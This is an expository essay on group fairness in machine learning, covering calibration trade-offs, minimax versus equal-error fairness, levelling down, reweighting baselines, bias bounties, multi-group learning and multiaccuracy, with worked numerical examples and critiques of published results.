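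Suppose 5% of people have a disease and the robust weights are 50:50. The formula multiplies the probability of disease by 10 and the probability of health by about 0.53. A patient with a true risk of 10% then gets a score of 68%, which is far too high for this population, though it would be right in one where half the people were ill. With a cut-off of 50%, the model flags everyone whose true risk is above 5%.

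The ranking of patients stays the same, and a developer who knows the weights can reverse the calculation to restore the probabilities, but a 50% cut-off would then miss the same cases as before. It makes more sense to keep calibrated probabilities and lower the cut-off separately, so that a doctor sees "10%" and the system still recommends a second look.

Wei and colleagues use the formula itself as a refitting method. They leave the trained network unchanged, choose the weights on a validation set and rescale the network's output. Their guarantee weakens as the network's original probabilities get further from the true ones, so a badly calibrated network is a poor starting point.

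Calibration can also conflict with equal error rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its scores were calibrated, meaning that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend. But among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had labelled Black defendants high-risk far more often than white defendants. Researchers then proved that no imperfect tool can have both calibrated scores and equal error rates if the groups reoffend at different rates.

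Suppose two groups have 1,000 patients each, with 500 ill in the first and 200 in the second. In both groups, a model detects 80% of the ill patients and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy ones. In the first group it flags 400 ill and 100 healthy patients, so a positive result is right 80% of the time. In the second it flags 160 ill and 160 healthy patients, so a positive result is right half the time.

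Some philosophers, including Hedden, argue that fairness requires scores to be calibrated within each group but does not require equal error rates. Hu objects that a tool calibrated for Black and white people, and for men and women, still won't be calibrated for every group a person belongs to unless it is perfectly accurate. Calibration, like worst-group accuracy, depends on which groups someone chose to check.

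### Equal errors or the lowest worst error?

A developer who wants to treat groups fairly could aim for equal error rates, or could try to make the highest error rate as low as possible. Group DRO does the second, which the fairness literature calls minimax fairness. The two aims can lead to very different models. Suppose these three are available, and group B makes up 10% of the population:

| Model | Error on A | Error on B | Average error |
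|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest average error | 5% | 20% | 6.5% |
| Lowest worst-group error | 8% | 15% | 8.7% |
| Equal errors | 16% | 16% | 16% |

The second model scores three points lower on group A and five points higher on group B than the first. The third removes the gap between the groups but scores lower on both than the second.

*Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) points out that no group has a lower error rate under an equal-error model than under the minimax model, which has the lowest worst-group error available. If the equal-error model has an error rate of $e$ for every group, no group's error rate under the minimax model can be above $e$. If any group's rate is below $e$, choosing the equal-error model means deliberately raising that group's errors. The paper also gives an algorithm for developers who will accept a somewhat higher worst-group error in exchange for better overall accuracy.

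When there are more than two groups, minimax can miss large differences between models because it compares only their highest error rates. Error rates of 15%, 14% and 14% count as no worse than 15%, 6% and 4%. A developer who reports only worst-group accuracy could pick the first model without noticing its higher error rates on the other groups. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) proposes minimising the highest error first, then the second highest among the models that achieve that minimum, and so on.

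Levelling down means reaching equality by making the better-off group worse off. Imagine a cancer-screening model that misses 10% of tumours in one group and 30% in another. Making it miss 30% in both would satisfy a rule of equal error rates, but it would leave 20 more of every 100 tumours in the first group undetected and help no one in the second.

In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023), Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell argue that many fairness methods do this in practice because the field defines fairness as a small gap between groups. They propose "levelling up" instead, by setting a minimum performance that every group must reach. For the screening model, the minimum could be detecting 85% of tumours in each group.

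Philosophers had already raised the levelling-down objection against egalitarianism in general. If equality is good in itself, harming the better-off seems to make things better in one way even when nobody benefits, which many people find absurd. Egalitarians commonly reply that equality is one value among several. Levelling down the screening model would then increase equality but make something else much worse, so an egalitarian can reject it overall.

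*Egalitarianism Defended* (Temkin, 2003) challenges a principle that may underlie the objection, roughly that one situation can't be better than another in any respect unless it is better for someone. Egalitarians can also reply that unequal treatment can be wrong because of how it came about, whatever the merits of equal outcomes.

These replies defend equality as a value, but they don't give a developer a reason to prefer the levelled-down screening model. Lazar and Stone offer a more practical standard, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and could be improved without unreasonably compromising its predictions for advantaged groups. Like minimax, this standard allows some loss of accuracy for the majority, but it doesn't specify how much loss is unreasonable.

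### Correct the proportions before measuring a price

Any accuracy lost elsewhere also depends on the model used for comparison. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (Asiaee and Aryan, 2026) argues that ERM is often the wrong baseline. If a minority makes up 10% of the training data but 30% of the patients a hospital will see, ERM optimises for the wrong population. A fairness method that gives the minority more influence may then appear to improve accuracy when it has only happened to correct the proportions.

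They recommend first reweighting the data towards the population in which the model will be used. Going all the way is not always best, because a few minority examples with large weights make the result unstable. If $\alpha$ is the minority's share of the training data and $\beta$ its share in use, they give it a weight of

$$\lambda=(1-\gamma)\,\beta+\gamma\,\alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. It should be larger when the minority has few examples or when the two groups need similar models. With shares of 10% and 30% and $\gamma=0.25$, the minority's weight is 25%. In practice, they choose $\gamma$ by cross-validation.

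Their main demonstration uses census data to predict who earns more than $50,000. Women made up 5% of 1,000 training examples and half the test population. The fairness method penalised differences in how often the model predicted a high income for men and women. It scored 76.2%, compared with 74.8% for ERM, an apparent gain of 1.4 points. But the reweighted model without the penalty scored 77.5%, so compared with that model, the fairness method showed a loss of 1.3 points.

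The argument is sound, but the size of the effect in this example is doubtful. In another experiment on the same data, women made up only 1% of 1,000 training examples, yet ERM scored 82.3% and reweighting added 0.1 points. It is hard to see why ERM would do seven points better with even fewer women. With 10% women, reweighting alone reached 83.1% and adding the fairness penalty lowered this to 78.5%, so the fairness method had no apparent advantage to explain away.

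That penalty equalises predictions, not accuracy, so these figures don't measure what is lost by raising WGA. The advice still applies to comparisons between ERM and group DRO. Group DRO leads by 3.6 points on an equal mix of Waterbirds groups, but the ERM model it beats was trained for a different mix. A fairer comparison would be with ERM that weights the groups equally, which Idrissi and colleagues found to be about as good as group DRO on that dataset's worst group.

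The correction requires group labels and a known target population, and it assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same. Asiaee and Aryan suggest group DRO when the mix of groups in the target population is uncertain.

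## Can one group be improved without making others worse?

Refitting a shared network can improve its accuracy on blond men but cause new mistakes on everyone else. A developer could instead keep the old model and use a new one only for the weak group. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (Globus-Harris, Kearns and Roth, 2022) turns this idea into a public competition. Software companies pay "bug bounties" to outsiders who find security flaws. A bias bounty rewards outsiders who both find a group on which a model does badly and supply a model that does better on it.

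### How a bias bounty works

A participant submits a pair of functions. The function $g$ decides whether an input belongs to the group, and $h$ makes predictions for its members. The organiser then takes these steps:

1. Measure on held-out data what share $\mu$ of the examples belong to the group, and by how much, $\Delta$, the error of $h$ on them is below that of the current model.
2. Accept the pair if $\mu\Delta$ is above a threshold. Globus-Harris and colleagues call such a pair a certificate of sub-optimality.
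3. Use $h$ for members of the group from now on, and the current model for everyone else.
4. Let the next participant compete against this new model.

Predictions outside the group stay the same, so overall error falls by $\mu\Delta$. Suppose a new model cuts the error from 30% to 20% for a group that makes up a tenth of the data. Overall error then falls by 0.1 × 0.1, or one percentage point. Error is always between 0% and 100%, so at most 100 updates of this size can occur, or 28 if the first model's error is 28%. An organiser who pays in proportion to $\mu\Delta$ therefore knows the largest possible bill in advance.

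The submitted model shows that improvement is possible. Without it, participants could claim rewards for groups such as blurry photographs, on which every model may do badly. The group function prevents cherry-picking because it must identify the existing model's failures among held-out examples that the participant has never seen.

With enough submissions, some pair could still pass by luck. Participants learn little about the held-out data, because they are told only whether the organiser accepted a pair, and the organiser can accept only a limited number. The amount of held-out data needed for a guarantee therefore grows slowly with the number of submissions. But it grows with the cube of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the smallest overall gain the organiser wants to detect reliably. With 1,000 submissions and 95% confidence, the published formula gives about 690 million examples for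 an $\epsilon$ of one percentage point and 690,000 for ten points. The formula covers the worst case, and real competitions have to use far less data and accept a weaker guarantee.

### When groups overlap

Updating the model for one group can undo an earlier gain for another if some people belong to both. The next table shows percentage error rates for an invented population with equal numbers of young women, older women, young men and older men.

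| | First model | After an update for women | After an update for young people | After a repair for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young women | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Older women | 30 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Young men | 30 | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Older men | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| All women | 30 | 15 | 20 | 15 |
| All young people | 30 | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Everyone | 30 | 22.5 | 18.5 | 16 |

The update for young people lowers their error from 20% to 12%, so the organiser accepts it. But young women now get the new model's predictions, which are worse for them, so the error for all women rises from 15% to 20%. The repair restores the predictions women got after the first update.

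After each update, the procedure checks whether any earlier version of the model does sufficiently better on any group it has already accepted. If so, it adds a repair for that group. A repair can harm another group and require a further repair, but the repairs must eventually stop because each one lowers overall error and counts towards the same limit as ordinary updates.

The finished model is a pointer decision list. To classify a person, it checks the groups from newest to oldest and stops at the first one that includes the person. It then either uses that group's model or follows a pointer to an earlier version of the list. The pointers keep the list short because it doesn't have to store copies of earlier versions.

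The guarantee is weaker for small groups. With high probability, a group's error will exceed its lowest error under any earlier version by no more than $\epsilon/\mu$, where $\mu$ is the group's share of the population. If $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, the margin is two points for a group that makes up half the population and ten points for one that makes up a tenth. For a group that makes up 1%, the margin is 100 points, so the guarantee offers no protection.

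An update can raise the error for a group that nobody has submitted yet. When Globus-Harris and colleagues predicted income in Oregon, updates for young and middle-aged people clearly raised the error for Native Americans, whose own update came later.

### Fixed and growing model classes

Suppose that a blood test indicates a disease above a value of 5 in group A and above 7 in group B. A fifth of each group has values between 5 and 7, spread evenly. If the model can use only one cut-off, helping one group hurts the other:

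| Model | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off of 5 for everyone | 0% | 20% |
| Cut-off of 6 for everyone | 10% | 10% |
| Cut-off of 7 for everyone | 20% | 0% |
| 7 for group B, 5 for everyone else | 0% | 0% |

The first three models belong to a fixed class, models with a single cut-off, and that restriction causes the trade-off in the first three rows. The fourth model is outside this class. A bias bounty enlarges the class with every accepted pair, so it can produce models like the fourth. In principle, a model that makes the best possible prediction for every input has the lowest possible error on every group at once.

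A clinic can use the fourth model only if it knows which group a patient belongs to. For most groups in this research, membership can't be known before the prediction, because it depends on the class label. For example, if the task is to predict hair colour, it isn't yet known whether a man belongs to the group "blond men". A participant could submit "men" as the group, but an update that helps men on average can hurt blond men.

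Suppose the current model misclassifies 1% of the 66,874 non-blond men in CelebA's training set and 60% of the 1,387 blond men, for a total of about 1,500 mistakes. A new model that labels every man "not blond" would make 1,387. With a low enough threshold, the organiser would accept the new model, and accuracy on blond men would fall from 40% to zero. A different loss could prevent this. If each misclassified blond man counted as ten mistakes, the totals would be about 9,000 for the current model and 13,900 for the new one, so the organiser would reject the update.

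Chest drains are a better fit, since a drain is visible in the X-ray. A hospital could send films without a drain to a model trained on such films and keep using the old model for the rest. If a program detects the drains, any guarantee applies to the films the program puts in the group, including any it puts there by mistake. Deng and Hsu (2024) note in *Multi-group Learning for Hierarchical Groups* that privacy or legal concerns may make attributes such as race unavailable during training or use.

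### Census data and student competitions

Globus-Harris and colleagues tested the procedure by predicting employment, income, health coverage and travel time from US census records in four states. Each dataset covered between 21,918 and 196,966 people. They began with a deliberately crude model, a decision tree with a single split, and submitted a deeper tree for each of 11 groups defined by race, sex or age. Once the procedure accepted a group's update, that group's error did not rise again. However, they used the same fifth of the data to decide which updates to accept and to calculate the reported errors, so this is weak evidence that the result would hold for new people.

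The order in which updates were submitted also mattered. In New York, the procedure accepted the updates for men and women under one order and rejected both under another. The final error for Black people differed by 6.5 points between the two orders. The paper gives a difference of 0.04 points for the whole population, which is inconsistent with its other figures. The three age groups cover everyone, and their differences of 4.0, 4.5 and 3.0 points can't combine to an overall difference of less than about 0.9 points.

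In 2022, 83 students in 36 teams took part in a trial. One of the most successful teams made 15 updates that lowered overall error from 27.96% to 16.68%. The first two, a new model for men and another for women, lowered it to 16.98%. Together they replaced the initial model for everyone, so about 97% of the gain came from replacing a poor model. The other 13 updates lowered error by a total of 0.3 points. The last update was for a group with 0.09% of the data, and the published percentages fit a drop from 14 mistakes to 8 among 25 people. The organisers showed participants the held-out error of every submission, which made it easier to find such gains by chance.

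*Diversified Ensembling* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger competition with 139 students and a much stronger first model. The teams predicted incomes in the southern United States from 485,906 census records. They submitted 6,914 pairs, of which one team produced 3,137 by brute force. The organisers accepted about 20 into the shared model. On separate test data, the shared model's squared error was 17,010.49, about 0.01% lower than the 17,012.32 of the best single-team model.

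One would expect small gains when the first model is already good. Still, knowledge of the subject seemed to help. Excluding the brute-force team, the organisers accepted 25.8% of the updates students designed by hand, compared with 13.6% of the automated ones. The repairs were also necessary, because each later update that replaced the model for everyone made at least one earlier group worse. The procedure returned any such group to an older version of the model.

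### How much data do small groups need?

Tosh and Hsu (2021) independently developed the same way of building the list in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*. Their algorithm, Prepend, starts with an ERM model and a fixed collection of groups and candidate models. In each round, it searches for the group-model pair that gives the largest improvement beyond a set tolerance and puts that pair at the front of the list. It stops when no pair's improvement exceeds the tolerance.

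Suppose that the smallest group makes up a share $\gamma$ of the data, and that the developer wants the error on every group to be within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate model for that group. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of examples that guarantees this for Prepend is

$$n\approx\frac{1}{\epsilon^3\gamma^2}.$$

Halving $\epsilon$ requires eight times as much data, and halving the size of the smallest group requires four times as much. Tosh and Hsu also give an algorithm that needs only about $1/(\epsilon^2\gamma)$ examples, so halving $\epsilon$ requires four times as much data and halving the size of the smallest group requires twice as much. But this algorithm must keep a weight for every combination of a group and a model. Its predictions are also partly random, so the same patient could get different answers on different days.

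*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) removes much of this difficulty. Its algorithm needs data in proportion to $1/\epsilon^2$ without keeping all those weights, and it can give fixed answers when a computer can put the inputs in order. Okoroafor also proved that, in general, no algorithm can do substantially better. Here $\epsilon$ limits the excess error multiplied by the group's share of the population, so keeping the excess below five points in a group that makes up 1% of the data requires an $\epsilon$ of 0.0005. In *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk*, Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues (2026) prove that less data is enough when each group has a candidate model that makes no mistakes on it, but the direct method is computationally intractable.

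Deng and Hsu compared Prepend with their own method on 12 census datasets, using groups that ranged from broad (one race) to narrow (young men of one race). Their method starts with the broad groups and switches to a narrower group's model only if that model is clearly better. It matched or beat Prepend on almost every group. When predicting income in California, Prepend used the models for narrow groups too readily and overfitted. Separate models for groups helped less when the base model was already strong, such as a large collection of decision trees.

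### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Other methods correct a finished model's probabilities instead of replacing its predictions for whole groups. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced two standards for the corrected model. A model is multiaccurate if its average prediction is close to the true rate in every group from a chosen collection. It is multicalibrated if this also holds among the members of each group who received the same prediction.

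Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of illness for half of the patients over 70 and a 30% risk for the other half, but 20% of each half fall ill. The average prediction for the over-70s is correct, so the model can be multiaccurate, but it isn't multicalibrated. Both criteria can be applied to a very large number of groups, which may overlap.

*Multiaccuracy* (Kim, Ghorbani and Zou, 2018) describes a method for correcting a model with a small set of labelled examples. A simple second model, the auditor, learns to predict the first model's errors from the input. If it succeeds, the method shifts the first model's predictions to reduce those errors, and repeats the process until the auditor can no longer predict the errors. The developer doesn't need group labels or access to the model's internals.

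They tried this on a network trained on CelebA to classify faces as male or female. They used two other photo collections: LFW+a, in which 79% of the people are men, and PPB, which is smaller and more balanced by sex and skin colour. The table shows error rates in per cent. "Retrained" means they refitted the network's last two layers on the auditor's data.

| Group | LFW+a: original | Corrected | Retrained | PPB: original | Corrected | Retrained |
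|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 23.1 | 11.3 | 11.2 | 21.6 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
| Men | 0.7 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Black or dark-skinned women | 20.4 | 8.2 | 11.6 | 39.8 | 12.5 | 6.8 |
| Everyone | 5.4 | 4.1 | 3.8 | 9.9 | 3.9 | 2.2 |

The correction greatly reduced the error for women, but the error for men more than quadrupled on both collections. On the 6,880 test images from LFW+a, the corrected model made about 170 fewer mistakes on women and 135 more on men. These counts give an overall error of 4.9%, so the published 4.1% appears to be wrong.

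Kim and colleagues say the method has a "do-no-harm" property and conclude that it doesn't harm groups the model already classifies well. Their theorem is weaker, because it allows a group's error to rise to three times its old value plus a margin. They call this bound very pessimistic, and on two other tasks, predicting income and a partly simulated disease, error fell in every group they reported. They also acknowledge that poorly trained original models may explain some of the gains.

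Similar doubts apply to multicalibration. *Discretization-free Multicalibration through Loss Minimization over Tree Ensembles* (2025) reports that correction after training usually helps, but that ordinary training sometimes works so well that there is little left to correct. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) offers a way to measure and correct multicalibration using only weak labels, which is useful when clean labels are scarce.

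### When the held-out data differ from use

These checks all assume that the held-out examples resemble the cases the model will be used on. For example, a hospital might use patients from its wards, whose lung collapses are mostly large, to test a new model for X-rays that show no chest drain. The model could pass and still do worse than the old one in an emergency department, where more of the collapses are small.

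Globus-Harris and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and a related one, that the data may lack the features needed to predict well for some group. They suggest collecting better data on a group if its error stays high after many people have tried to lower it. But the group may also be inherently hard to predict, or the participants may have run out of ideas. In the larger student competition, 34 of the 45 teams got no updates into the shared model.
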